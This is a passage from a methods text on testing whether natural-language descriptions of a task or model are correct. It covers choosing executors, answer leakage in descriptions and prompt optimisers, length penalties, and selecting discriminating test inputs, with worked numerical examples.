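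Using the *described* model as the executor is worse still. If the review classifier is a language model, it may still call reviews negative when they mention price, even while following description A, "say whether the review is positive". Description A would then match the classifier's outputs 100% of the time, although it leaves out the price rule. A null instruction would reveal the problem by also scoring 100%. Using an executor with different training avoids this problem.

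### Reporting scores from several executors

The table below uses the plural task again, with 80 regular nouns out of 100. The numbers are invented, but each executor behaves in a way described above. The small model can add a letter, but when asked for a plural it often gives a definition instead. The literal model follows the description exactly and can form plurals correctly. The correcting model writes the right plural nearly every time, whichever description it is given.

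| Executor | "Add 's' to the end of each word" | "Give the plural of the word" |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 76 | 61 |
| Capable, literal model | 80 | 97 |
| Capable, correcting model | 97 | 97 |
| Average | 84.3 | 85.0 |

The wrong description scores 15 points higher than the other description with the small model, 17 points lower with the literal model, and the same with the correcting model. A researcher who used only one of these models could reach any of the three conclusions. Averaging across the models gives the two descriptions nearly equal scores and hides the disagreement, so the results should always include each model's score.

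The worst score across executors is useful to someone who doesn't know which model will follow the description, but it can mislead as a test of correctness. Here the worst score is 76 for the wrong description and 61 for the correct one, because the small model can't do the task reliably even with a correct instruction. Excluding executors that fail with a verified instruction changes the worst scores to 80 for the wrong description and 97 for the correct one. If no verified instruction exists, the researcher can check whether each executor can do the task from solved examples.

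With more descriptions, it also helps to report how far the executors agree on the ranking. A common measure is *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) quotes a value of 0.238 from Cao and colleagues (2024) for how well models agree on which prompts work best. Interpreting W requires knowing the number of executors, because m executors that rank at random have an average W of 1/m. A value of 0.238 would be below the chance average for three executors but would show some real agreement among ten.

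The executors should also come from different developers where possible. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that prompts generally transferred better between sizes of the same model than between different types of model, so testing on three sizes of one model is weaker than testing on three unrelated models.

### Using a program as a literal executor

Some descriptions can be turned into code, which applies the rule exactly as written. Efrat and Levy pointed out that a single line of Python could find a particular word, a task GPT-2 failed 98% of the time. "Add 's' to the end of each word" is just as easy to program. The code turns "life" into "lifes" and scores 80 out of 100 in the example. This score is the value of c, which the correcting model's score did not show.

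A language model that writes the program is also an executor. Given "Add 's' to the end of each word", it may treat this as an instruction to form plurals and include a list of irregular nouns. The researcher can see that list in the code, but can't see why a model following the description directly wrote "lives" for "life". To limit such additions, the researcher can withhold the test inputs and targets from the model writing the code, tell it to implement only what the description specifies, and then read the program. The code also shows which reading of an ambiguous description the model used. For "Reverse the input", it will reverse either the letters or the meaning, and the researcher can request a separate program for each reading.

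"Give the plural of the word" is the better description, but it is harder to program fairly because the code needs knowledge of English that the description leaves unstated. A low score may then mean only that the program's list of irregular nouns is incomplete. Sentiment is even harder to program. For the review classifier, a sensible compromise is to have a model judge the sentiment and a program apply the price rule by checking for a currency sign or words such as "cost" and "expensive". The executor then can't skip the rule by defaulting to its usual behavior, though the word list may miss some mentions of price.

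### Whether a description only has to suit its intended reader

Someone might object that these precautions are unnecessary because it is always a particular model that follows a description. If a company uses only one model to form plurals, and "Add 's' to the end of each word" gets that model to write them correctly, then the instruction works, and it doesn't matter how a literal program or a small model would handle it.

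Scoring a description with a single model is right when the description is a prompt for that model. S(d, E) then measures exactly what the company wants to know, and testing on other executors is useful mainly in case the company later changes models. The chess results suggest that such a change can turn a gain into a loss.

The objection is much weaker when the text is a claim about a task or a described model. Suppose an auditor reads "Add 's' to the end of each word" in a report on a model whose outputs include "lives". The description may have scored 97% because the executor corrected it, but the auditor can't know this and will predict "lifes". If a programmer builds a replacement from the description, it will also output "lifes". Even if the description is meant only for auditors, the executor in the test should read it as they would, and a model that silently corrects mistakes is a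 poor substitute for a person who reads the report literally.

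## Worked examples and length inside the description

A description that contains some of the answers can raise the score of almost any executor. Suppose a describer writes, "Give the plural of the word. For example, cat becomes cats, wolf becomes wolves and child becomes children." An executor could get "wolf" right by following the instruction, by finding "wolf" in the list, or by noticing what the three pairs have in common, and its score would be the same in each case.

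*Example leakage* occurs when a description includes input-output pairs or answers that raise its score without stating the rule. It takes several forms that need different precautions.

| What the description contains | Example | How it raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| A stated rule | "Give the plural of the word" | The executor applies it to any noun |
| Copied test answers | "Wolf becomes wolves", when "wolf" is a test input | The executor looks up the answer |
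| Copied training pairs | "Cat becomes cats", when "cat" is not a test input | The executor works out the task from the pairs |
| A hint about the labels | "Four in five of these reviews are negative" | The executor makes better guesses |

### What separate example sets prevent

Honovich and colleagues' separate induce and execute sets stop a describer from copying test answers, because it never sees them.

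The protection is weaker when the test set is public, since a model may have memorised it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, after answering a multiple-choice question, went on to write out the next questions in the test set, with their options and correct answers. Of the next 15, 14 matched completely, and none of the leaked questions had been in the prompt. A base model is trained only to continue text, so a describer that follows instructions is less likely to run on like this. It could still use a memorised answer as an example, so it's worth searching every description for the test inputs.

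Keeping separate training and test sets does not stop a describer from copying training pairs into its description. A describer given five pairs can repeat them, and the executor then has an ordinary *few-shot prompt*, which teaches a task through solved examples. Some optimisers produce such prompts on purpose. MIPROv2, a widely used one, searches for an instruction and a set of examples together, so the finished prompt's score depends on both.

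There is some evidence that models use solved examples and instructions differently. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) identified the 20 *attention heads* that mattered most when small Llama models did a task from solved examples, and the 20 that mattered most when the models worked from instructions. (Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another.) The two lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

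The researchers also turned each list into a pattern of activity to add to the model while it ran. Adding both patterns usually helped more than adding one, although for some models adding the same pattern twice did about as well. So an executor may use a partly separate mechanism to infer the task from examples than to follow a stated rule, and a high score on a description that contains both doesn't show that the rule contributed anything.

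Some rules are hard to state precisely, though, and examples can clarify them. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes a system that answered a question with "Michael J. Fox" when the benchmark wanted "Michael Andrew Fox". That correction alone might suggest that every answer should be a full legal name, so the method generated several related examples. One asked for another actor's full name. Another asked for the professional name of the actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson ("Whoopi Goldberg"). A third repeated the clues about Fox but asked for his professional name, which made "Michael J. Fox" correct.

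Yuan and Qian used these examples as training data for a prompt search, but the same kind of example would also suit a description. An example near the edge of a rule shows the reader where the rule stops. Three more regular plurals after "cat becomes cats" would add almost nothing.

### Leakage in prompt optimisation

Automatic prompt optimisers have many opportunities to leak answers, because they revise a prompt by studying its failures, often with the correct answers to hand. Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGrad*, measured how far the answers travel. Their method improves the prompts of several language models that work on a question in turn:

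1. When the final answer is wrong, the method adds a hint to one model's prompt and checks whether the final answer becomes right. The hint can include the correct answer.
2. If the hint works, the method keeps what the hinted model wrote. This is a *pseudo-label*, an example of what that model should have written in the first place.
3. A language model compares the pseudo-label with the failed output and writes advice on changing the prompt. The researchers call this a sample-level gradient.
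4. A language model groups similar pieces of advice and turns each group into one general recommendation, an abstracted gradient, which an optimiser uses to rewrite the prompt.

The researchers had a language-model judge look for correct answers at each stage. It found them in 218 of 973 pseudo-labels (22.4%), 112 of 973 sample-level gradients (11.5%) and none of the 312 abstracted gradients. Generalising the advice clearly removed many of these answers. But the judge may have missed some, and even a perfect judge could find none in 312 if the true rate were about 1%.

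Yet 3 of the 48 final prompts contained material specific to particular cases. Chu and colleagues point out that the optimiser also receives a few example cases when it rewrites a prompt, so such material can also enter that way. The material isn't necessarily an answer. For example, one of their published prompts includes a template for the politician Dan Boren's date of birth with the date left blank, which shows the executor what kind of sentence to look for without giving the date.

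*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) created a stronger incentive for leakage. It searched for guidelines that would help people include everything a model needs to know. During the search, a language model played the user. It received an incomplete question, the full reference answer and a draft guideline, and wrote a better prompt. A second model, the solver, saw only that prompt. The search kept guidelines that led the solver to correct answers.

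The easiest way to score well is to put the answer in the prompt. When nothing prevented copying, the prompts became more similar to the reference answers as the search went on. One guideline for programming tasks had the writer spell out the reference solution's initial variable values, its loop bounds, and whether a comparison used "<" or "<=", which leaves a solver little to work out.

Richter and colleagues limited this with a measure of overlap:

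λ = |(P ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

P, A and Q are the sets of six-character sequences in the prompt, the reference answer and the original question. The denominator is the number of sequences that are in the answer but not in the question, and λ is the share of these that also appear in the prompt. Suppose an answer contains 200 different sequences, 50 of which are also in the question. If 60 of the other 150 appear in the prompt, λ is 0.4.

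For each dataset, the researchers measured the overlap in complete, well-written prompts and set the limit near the highest value. The limits ranged from 0.25 for programming to 0.45 for school maths, so a prompt with a λ of 0.4 would fail for programming but pass for school maths. The writer had up to eight attempts to produce an acceptable prompt. If all eight failed, the solver received the original question.

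This measure misses short answers. If a long solution ends in 42, a prompt that reveals only the 42 may share no six-character sequence with it. The researchers therefore also rejected prompts with phrases such as "the final answer is". In a sample of prompts written for medical questions before any optimisation, this raised the share rejected from 6.7% to 18.0%. Neither check catches a paraphrase, and the researchers acknowledge that the search still scored guidelines too highly when they accidentally leaked answers.

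Phrase filters can also reject harmless text. *EMO* (2026), another method for improving prompts, uses one to block text that states the answer. An earlier version of the filter also blocked an instruction about formatting the answer, because it treated a dollar sign in the instruction as the start of a number.

The six-character measure would be nearly useless for descriptions of simple tasks, because words like "cats" and "lives" are too short to contain a six-character sequence. Searching for each test input next to its output works better. Richter and colleagues tried another option, which is to have a model reconstruct the reference answer from the prompt. On the three question-answering datasets, the model did about as well with the optimised prompts as with complete versions of the questions, which is some evidence that the optimised prompts contained little extra information about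 the answers.

The programming prompts revealed more because stating a rule that covers only one input also gives the answer for that input. One task was to check whether a string represents an integer. For an empty string, the reference program returned "None" instead of "False", which nobody could have guessed from the task. "Return None for an empty string" is therefore part of an accurate description of the program, but it is also the answer to one of the tests.

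### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

An explanation of a single output can leak that output by repeating it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, give the example of a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The options were passing out, death and exhaustion, and the explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A simulator can pick "exhaustion" from that sentence without reading the question.

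Their score, LAS, separates such cases from the rest. For each input, a simulator predicts the model's output three times, from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Put the case in the *leaking* group if the simulator was right from the explanation alone, and in the *non-leaking* group otherwise.
2. In each group, subtract the simulator's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both.
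3. Average the two differences, giving each group equal weight.

Suppose 85 of 100 explanations leak. In that group, explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 50 to 84, a gain of 34/85, or 0.40. In the other 15 cases, the simulator gets six right with or without the explanation, so the gain is zero. The ordinary gain over all 100 cases is 0.34, but LAS is (0.40 + 0)/2, or 0.20.

Equal weighting keeps a large group of leaking explanations from dominating the score, but it makes the score noisy when one group is small. Human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one of the paper's datasets and about 97% on the other. At 97%, a sample of 100 has only three non-leaking cases, so changing one of those predictions moves LAS by 0.17. The grouping is also approximate, because a simulator guessing among three options is right a third of the time even if the explanation reveals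 nothing.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, because a good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. The adjustment is meant to test whether the explanation does more than reveal the answer.

Parts of this method also apply to descriptions of whole tasks. Predicting from the input alone is the same as giving the executor a null instruction. Predicting from the explanation alone becomes a test where the executor gets the description but no input. In that test, "Give the plural of the word" should be useless, because there is no word to make plural.

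This test detects hints about how common each label is. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews are negative and an executor with no description is right half the time on both kinds. When it is told that most of the reviews are negative, it answers "negative" every time, and its overall accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. It would also answer "negative" from the description alone, without seeing any input, so the 80 negative reviews form the leaking group and the 20 positive ones form the non-leaking group. The gain is 0.5 in the leaking group and −0.5 in the non-leaking group, so LAS is zero.

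But the test doesn't detect a list of answers. If the description contains "wolf becomes wolves" among 50 other pairs, an executor still needs the input word to give the right plural. The test also misses a key to disguised labels, such as the classes-as-concepts baseline. To detect a list, the researcher should group the test inputs by whether they appear in the description and compare the gains in the two groups. If only the inputs that appear show a gain, the executor is looking up answers.

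### Charging for length

A description that just lists the answers can score perfectly, so it seems reasonable to give some credit for being short. The *two-part code* is a principled way to do this. In the version from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Alice and Bob both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If Bob would predict a label with probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send it. Bob doesn't start with Alice's model of the labels, so she has to send that too, and its bits count toward the total.

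With a task description as the model and an executor as Bob, the total is

L = L(d) + Σₓ −log₂ p(y | x, d)

L(d) is the length of the description in bits, and the sum is the number of bits needed to send the outputs once Bob has the description. The description is worth sending if L(d) and the sum together are fewer bits than the outputs would take without a description.

If a label has two equally likely values, encoding it takes 1 bit when Bob knows nothing else. In this example, a 120-bit description reduces that to 0.1 bits per label, roughly what Bob would achieve if he were right 98.7% of the time and judged his own reliability correctly. For 100 labels, the total is 120 + 10 = 130 bits with the description and 100 without it. For 1,000 labels, it is 120 + 100 = 220 bits with the description and 1,000 without it. The description reduces the total only when there are more than about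 133 labels.

Counting bits this way works well against copied answers. Copying out a film review with its label may take hundreds of bits, and if the copy helps with only that review, it saves at most one bit. But a few short training pairs, such as "cat becomes cats", can help with thousands of other nouns. They can easily save more bits than they take up, so a length penalty won't distinguish them from a stated rule.

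The result also depends on how one converts words to bits. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) considers two methods for English. One uses a language model, which can compress ordinary text to about 1 bit per character because it can predict much of what comes next. The other uses a fixed list of 875 words, at 10 bits per word. Standard computer text, at 8 bits per character, takes many more bits than either.

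"Say whether the review is positive" has 34 characters, and so does "Alc messenger SYSTEM precipitation", the random string that did well in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Each takes 272 bits in the 8-bit code. If every word takes the same number of bits, the random string is shorter, since it has four words instead of six. The sentence is far shorter in a code based on a language model, because the model gives "precipitation" a very low probability after "SYSTEM".

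A specially designed code can make a text look shorter than it is. In an example from *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, a small grammar takes 272 bits in ordinary characters. A compact code encodes the rules in 39 bits, but the sections before the rules take another 192, for a total of 231. Anyone comparing descriptions by length should therefore choose one coding model in advance and use it for all of them.

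A more serious difficulty is that the total includes the length of Alice's message but not what Bob already knows. "Give the plural of the word" is short because the executor knows that "child" becomes "children". With an executor that judges sentiment by default, "Do the usual thing with each review" may work as well as a proper description of the sentiment task, and sending nothing is shorter still. The text that relies most on the executor prior then gives the shortest total, even though a person learns nothing from it about what the task is.

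A length penalty also works against describing rare exceptions. In the review example, description B adds ", but call it negative if it mentions price" to description A. That is 43 characters, or about 43 bits at 1 bit per character. A is right on 90% of reviews, so encoding each label takes about 0.47 bits with A and almost none with B. The added words save more bits than they use after about 92 reviews, so B only narrowly beats A on a test set of 100. If the price rule changed only 1% of the labels, B would need about 530 reviews to beat A. With a small test set, a length penalty can therefore select a description that leaves out the oddity an auditor wants to find.

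### Removing examples and limiting length

The simplest check is to remove the examples and score the description again. The numbers in the table below are invented. Both descriptions come with the same five solved pairs, none of which are in the test set.

| What the executor receives | "Give the plural of the word" | "Write the correct output for each word" |
|---|---|---|
| The text and the original pairs | 97 | 95 |
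| The text and five fresh pairs | 97 | 94 |
| The text alone | 96 | 4 |
| The pairs alone | 94 | 94 |

The descriptions look almost equally good with the pairs included, but the second is useless without them. The pairs alone score 94, so even the first description's 97 would be weak evidence that its wording is good if the researcher hadn't also tested the text by itself.

Replacing the example pairs with fresh ones shows whether the particular examples matter. If random replacements work just as well, the originals were acting as ordinary demonstrations. If the score falls, the originals may have contained test answers, or they may have been well-chosen edge cases. To find out which, the researcher can check which test inputs the executor now gets wrong. If they are the same words as in the original pairs, or close variants, the pairs were probably leaking test answers. If removing "sheep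 becomes sheep" causes errors on "deer" and "salmon", the example was clarifying the rule, and a fresh example of an unchanging plural should restore the score.

The score can also fall because the examples showed the executor what format to use, unless a fixed part of the prompt already does so. Another control is to shuffle the outputs among the examples, as Davidson and colleagues did to make uninformative prompts. This keeps the format and removes the connection between input and output, but an executor that treats the examples as correct may follow the wrong pairs and do worse than it would with no examples.

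A length limit prevents the describer from listing many answers. At two words per pair, a 50-word description can hold at most 25 plurals. But it can easily hold the five pairs in the table, so the removal test is still needed. A very tight limit will also cut out genuine exceptions.

Plotting the score against description length helps the researcher choose a word limit. The researcher can ask for descriptions of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 words and score each one. A simple rule such as "give the plural" should reach its best score almost immediately. A list of test answers gains about one correct output for each pair it adds, so its score keeps climbing. Demonstrations tend to help a lot at first and then level off, which produces a curve much like a rule's, so the researcher should also plot the scores with the examples removed. For the review classifier, the score would reach 90% at six words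 (description A) and 100% at 14 words (description B), so a ten-word limit would have hidden the price rule.

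## Vague descriptions and the choice of test inputs

A description can contain a clear rule and no copied answers and still be wrong, because a few examples often fit several rules. In an example from Honovich and colleagues, the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot". The task could be to write the words that contain the letter T or the words that have three letters. Both descriptions score 100% on this input. On "Cats are not big", the letter rule gives "Cats, not" and the length rule gives "are, not, big", so one test with that sentence can distinguish them.

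A *discriminating input* is one for which two competing descriptions call for different outputs. If a test set has none, both descriptions get the same score, however many inputs it contains. Honovich and colleagues report that five examples were typically enough to determine the rule for their 24 tasks, but they expected more ambiguity in complicated tasks, such as those that need detailed annotation guidelines.

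### Vague, wrong and incomplete descriptions

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 functions with known rules to test how well automated methods can describe them. One function gives the capital of a country, except that it returns "undefined" for countries in South America. If a test uses only France, Germany and Japan, all three of these descriptions could score 100%:

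| Description | Problem | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Name a city in the country" | Many different rules satisfy it | Australia, where executors may write "Sydney" or "Canberra" |
| "Give the country's capital" | It is wrong for South America | Peru |
| "For countries outside South America, give the capital" | It leaves out what happens in South America | Peru |

"Name a city in the country" is an *underspecified description*, because several input-output rules satisfy it. "Give the country's capital" is precise but wrong outside the test set. The description that excludes South America is correct on a narrower domain.

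Adding Peru to the test lowers the scores of the last two descriptions equally, because an executor will probably write "Lima" with either. The researcher can tell them apart by letting the executor reply that a description doesn't cover an input, and by reporting coverage separately from accuracy on the covered inputs. Suppose 10 of 100 test countries are in South America. "Give the country's capital" then has 100% coverage and 90% accuracy, while the narrower description has 90% coverage and 100% accuracy. An auditor would normally prefer the narrower one, since it shows where more testing is needed.

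### How an executor's default reading hides vagueness

Given the description "Name a city in the country" and the input "France", most executors will write "Paris". The description then gets credit for a choice the executor made. Testing with a null instruction may not reveal this, because an executor given only "France" could write a paragraph about French history.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models fill such gaps. They collected 20 requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements for its job, and the researchers checked whether the model met the other 10 anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of its outputs. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but 22.9% for conditional requirements,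 such as mentioning visas when the trip is international.

The review classifier's price rule is conditional in the same way. An executor is unlikely to guess it, so a description that omits it should lose points if some of the test reviews mention price. An omitted format is more likely to go unnoticed. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and o3-mini, the one that reasons before answering, guessed the most requirements. Newer executors may well guess even more of what a description leaves out, which would make its gaps harder to detect.

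The guesses were also unreliable across model versions. When Yang and colleagues switched to a newer version of the same model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely, on average, to write text that is easy to skim.

A researcher can find vague descriptions without any target outputs by running each description several times with the randomness left on, repeating this with executors from different developers, and looking for inputs on which the outputs differ. Outputs can also differ because executors make mistakes, so the researcher should compare the amount of disagreement with that for a precise description of similar difficulty.

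Agreement among executors is weaker evidence, since they may all write "Paris" for France even when the description is vague. A stricter check is to have a model rewrite the description in several precise ways, such as "Give the capital" and "Give the largest city", and run each version separately. These two versions produce the same answer for France but different answers for Australia.

People also differ over what a vague explanation implies. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one model's explanation was that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this let them predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed, because the explanation didn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

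### How many random inputs a test needs

Suppose two rival descriptions call for different outputs on a share q of all inputs. The chance that n random inputs include none of these is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If two rival descriptions differ on 2% of inputs, the chance that a random test set of 100 includes none of those inputs is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The rivals would then get exactly the same score, even with a perfect executor. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 149 test inputs. In general it takes about 3/q, where q is the fraction of inputs on which the rivals differ, so a difference on one input in a thousand requires about 3,000.

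A single discriminating input isn't enough if the executor makes mistakes. At 90% accuracy on 100 inputs, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference between these two descriptions. The researcher can do better by comparing them input by input.

Suppose one description scores 90% and another 96% on the same 100 inputs. If the scores came from separate samples, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it would be weak evidence. Because the inputs are shared, the strength of the evidence depends on how the two descriptions' errors overlap. If the second description was right on six inputs where the first was wrong, and never the reverse, two equally good descriptions would produce a split that uneven only 3% of the time. If the second was right on all 10 inputs where the first was wrong, but wrong on 4 where the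 first was right, the difference is still six points, but equally good descriptions would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

Only the inputs on which the results differ help to rank the two descriptions. At q = 0.02, a random sample needs 500 inputs to include about 10 of them. It usually takes less work to run both descriptions on a large pool of unlabelled inputs and obtain targets only for those on which the outputs differ. The researcher still needs a random test set for the overall score, because selecting disagreements distorts it.

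### What larger and better-chosen tests found

Research on computer programs shows how much small test sets can overstate correctness. Computers follow programs literally, so the errors in these studies don't come from an executor misreading or correcting the text.

In text-to-SQL, a model translates an English question into SQL, a language for querying databases. A common check is to run the model's query and a reference query on a single database and compare the results. But a search for people named Alice who are "34 or over" gives the same result as a search for Alices who are "over 34" unless the database contains an Alice who is exactly 34.

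Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, looked for databases that would expose such differences. For each reference query, they generated an average of 94 *neighbour queries* by changing one thing at a time, such as a number, a comparison sign or a column name. On the original databases, 5% of the neighbours gave the same results as their references. The researchers then generated 1,000 random databases for each database structure and kept a database only if it distinguished a neighbour from its reference when the ones already kept did not. This left an average of 42 databases per query, which together distinguished more than 99% of the neighbours from their references.

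They used these databases to recheck 21 sets of model-written queries. Testing on the single original database had overstated accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and by 11.0 points on the hardest questions. To check the new tests, they examined 100 queries that had passed these tests but failed an older comparison of the query text, and judged all 100 correct.

The number of databases mattered less than their content. Testing on one randomly generated database produced the same verdicts on the 21 sets as testing on the whole collection. The generator was designed to include values close to those in the reference query, such as ages of 33, 34 and 35. Zhong and colleagues still recommend the full collection, since no single database distinguishes every neighbour from the reference query.

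Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found a larger overstatement in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming tasks. They increased its average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. ChatGPT wrote about 30 difficult inputs for each task, and a program made many small changes to them to produce more. One task was to list the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program passed the original tests even though its last step turned the sorted list into a set, which doesn't preserve order. Two lists containing 6, 8 and 1 exposed the mistake.

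The new tests also changed the ranking. ChatGPT had beaten Phind-CodeLlama by 73.2% to 71.3%, but it lost by 63.4% to 67.1% once the new tests were included. These models are long out of date, but a second experiment, on how few tests would have been enough, is still useful for choosing inputs. The results for GPT-4 were:

| Tests | Average number per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
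| Original, plus tests that reach every branch of the reference program | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Original, plus tests that expose small artificial bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Original, plus tests that expose other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All tests | 764.1 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per task therefore produced most of the drop, provided those tests had caught real mistakes by other models. This suggests collecting rival task descriptions from several describers, as well as creating artificial ones through small edits, such as changing "three-letter words" to "four-letter words".

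A correct program or description can fail a discriminating input. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference programs, one of which treated 31 December 1999 as an invalid date. Some of the task instructions were also vague enough that a program could follow a reasonable reading and still fail. Using the described model's own outputs as targets avoids wrong reference answers.

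### Choosing each input after seeing the last answer

Both projects chose their tests in advance. If a researcher can query the described model at any time, they can use each answer to choose the next input. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, developed an algorithm that does this for programs. Adapted to task descriptions, it works as follows:

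1. Have a language model write rival descriptions that fit all the known examples, and give each a weight for how plausible it is.
2. Run every rival on a pool of candidate inputs.
3. Choose the input on which the predicted outputs disagree most.
4. Run the described model on that input.
5. Discard the rivals that predicted a different output, or reduce their weights if the executor is unreliable.
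6. Repeat until one rival, or a group that gives the same outputs throughout the pool, has more than half the total weight.

When an executor always gives the same output for the same description and input, the right measure of disagreement is the entropy of the predicted outputs, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the total weight of the rivals that predict a given output. The entropy is zero if all the rivals agree and highest when the weight is spread evenly over many outputs.

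Four descriptions that fit the coffee example can illustrate one round. They are "write the words containing T," "write the three-letter words," "write the three-letter words containing T," and "write every word except the second and third." Each starts with a weight of 1/4.

| Candidate input | Contains T | Three letters | Three letters and contains T | All but second and third | Entropy (bits) |
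|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee is not hot | The, not, hot | The, not, hot | The, not, hot | The, not, hot | 0 |
| The soup was too hot | The, too, hot | The, was, too, hot | The, too, hot | The, too, hot | 0.81 |
| The sofa is too soft | The, too, soft | The, too | The, too | The, too, soft | 1 |
| The tall man sat | The, tall, sat | The, man, sat | The, sat | The, sat | 1.5 |
| Cats are not big | Cats, not | are, not, big | not | Cats, big | 2 |

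The researcher chooses "Cats are not big" because each rival description predicts a different output. If the described model writes "not", only "three-letter words containing T" remains, and both of the descriptions that Honovich and colleagues considered are wrong. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), which compares how people and models explore, measures the information from a test as log₂ of the ratio of hypotheses before the test to hypotheses after it. Going from four hypotheses to one gives log₂(4/1), or 2 bits. If the researcher had chosen "The soup was too hot", the model would have written "The, too, hot". That would have left three hypotheses and given only log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits.

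Chan and Cotterell also prove an upper limit on the number of queries. If no predicted output ever has more than half the weight, each answer removes at least half of the remaining weight. A correct program that starts with 1/64 of the weight then has more than half of it within six queries. The pool still has to be about as large as a random test set, or it may contain no discriminating inputs, but the described model has to answer only a few of the inputs in the pool.

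They tested the algorithm on CodeARC, a benchmark in which a language model works out a hidden Python function by querying it. Compared with a language-model agent alone, the algorithm improved accuracy for most models, by up to 22 percentage points, and used up to 10.5 fewer examples. Its accuracy was limited by how well the language model judged which programs were plausible.

Other researchers have applied the same idea outside programming. Scoring every possible experiment is impossible, so in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a language model proposes a limited number and the procedure picks the most informative. *ATLAS* (2026) starts from random experiments and adjusts them to increase the disagreement between rival models of how an agent learns.

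*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict experimental results could use its predictions to choose informative experiments. This method needed roughly 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level of belief in the right conclusion. It was only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5 to choose, so a researcher who doesn't want to build the full procedure could reasonably start by asking a strong model for inputs that would distinguish between the rival descriptions.

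### When the procedure fails

The most serious failure occurs when none of the competing explanations is correct. *ProbeAudit* (2026) scores possible experiments by how well they separate competing explanations, but it assumes that someone has already listed the explanations and experiments. *BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark for experimental design, uses a similar measure and notes that that measure relies on a correct model of the possible outcomes, which researchers generally lack.

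If the described model's output matches none of the rivals, the researcher can see that they are all wrong and have a language model write new ones. But a wrong rival can also match the output in every round. Suppose all the rivals for the review classifier are versions of sentiment, such as "judge the whole review" and "judge the last sentence". The procedure will choose reviews whose last sentence differs in sentiment from the rest, and perhaps none of them will mention price, even if price affects the classifier's output. Including some random inputs gives the researcher a chance to find a rule that nobody has thought of.

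*FIND* shows how easily a model can miss such a rule. In one group of functions, the output was high for words related to a hidden concept. GPT-4 chose its own test words and tended to start with common ones such as "apple" and "dog", which are no help in finding a narrow concept such as arachnids. It succeeded on 56% of the functions with one concept or a combination of two. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten words to start with, including two related to the hidden concept, its success rate rose to 89%.

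Finding a discriminating input doesn't guarantee that the describer will use the result. In one run, the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 tried "bus", which scored 0.98, and "train", which scored 0.13. It still described the concept as "ground transportation vehicles", which includes trains.

Noisy executors cause a different problem, because an input can produce varied outputs without separating the rivals. Suppose an executor miscounts letters in a long sentence and gives one of two outputs with equal probability, whichever rival it is following. The output has an entropy of 1 bit but provides no information about which rival is right. The remedy is to run each rival several times and subtract the average entropy of the individual rivals' outputs from the entropy of all the outputs together. Here the result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

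The researcher should also lower the weights of rival descriptions rather than discard them. In the round above, suppose the executor gives the correct output for a rule 90% of the time and any particular wrong output 2% of the time. After the answer "not", the weight of "three-letter words containing T" rises from 25% to 0.90/(0.90 + 3 × 0.02), or 94%. Each of the other three falls to about 2%, so one executor mistake can't permanently eliminate the right description.

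Inputs can distinguish two rules only if the rules sometimes give different outputs, and the inputs that distinguish them best may never occur in practice. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, "team A won" and "team A scored more points" pick out the same real basketball games. But a randomly generated database might include a game that team A won with fewer points, and a test on that database could reject a correct query. Liu and colleagues reduced a similar risk by writing conditions for valid inputs, such as requiring a positive number, for 83 of the HumanEval tasks. Someone testing descriptions can restrict the pool of inputs in the same way, although unusual inputs belong in it if the public will be able to send the described model anything.

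### Wrong answers that are too easy to rule out

A description can also look better than it is because the alternatives in the test are poor. Schwettmann and colleagues graded descriptions in *FIND* by showing a model the description and three input-output pairs, one from the function being described and two from other functions. The model had to choose the pair that fitted the description.

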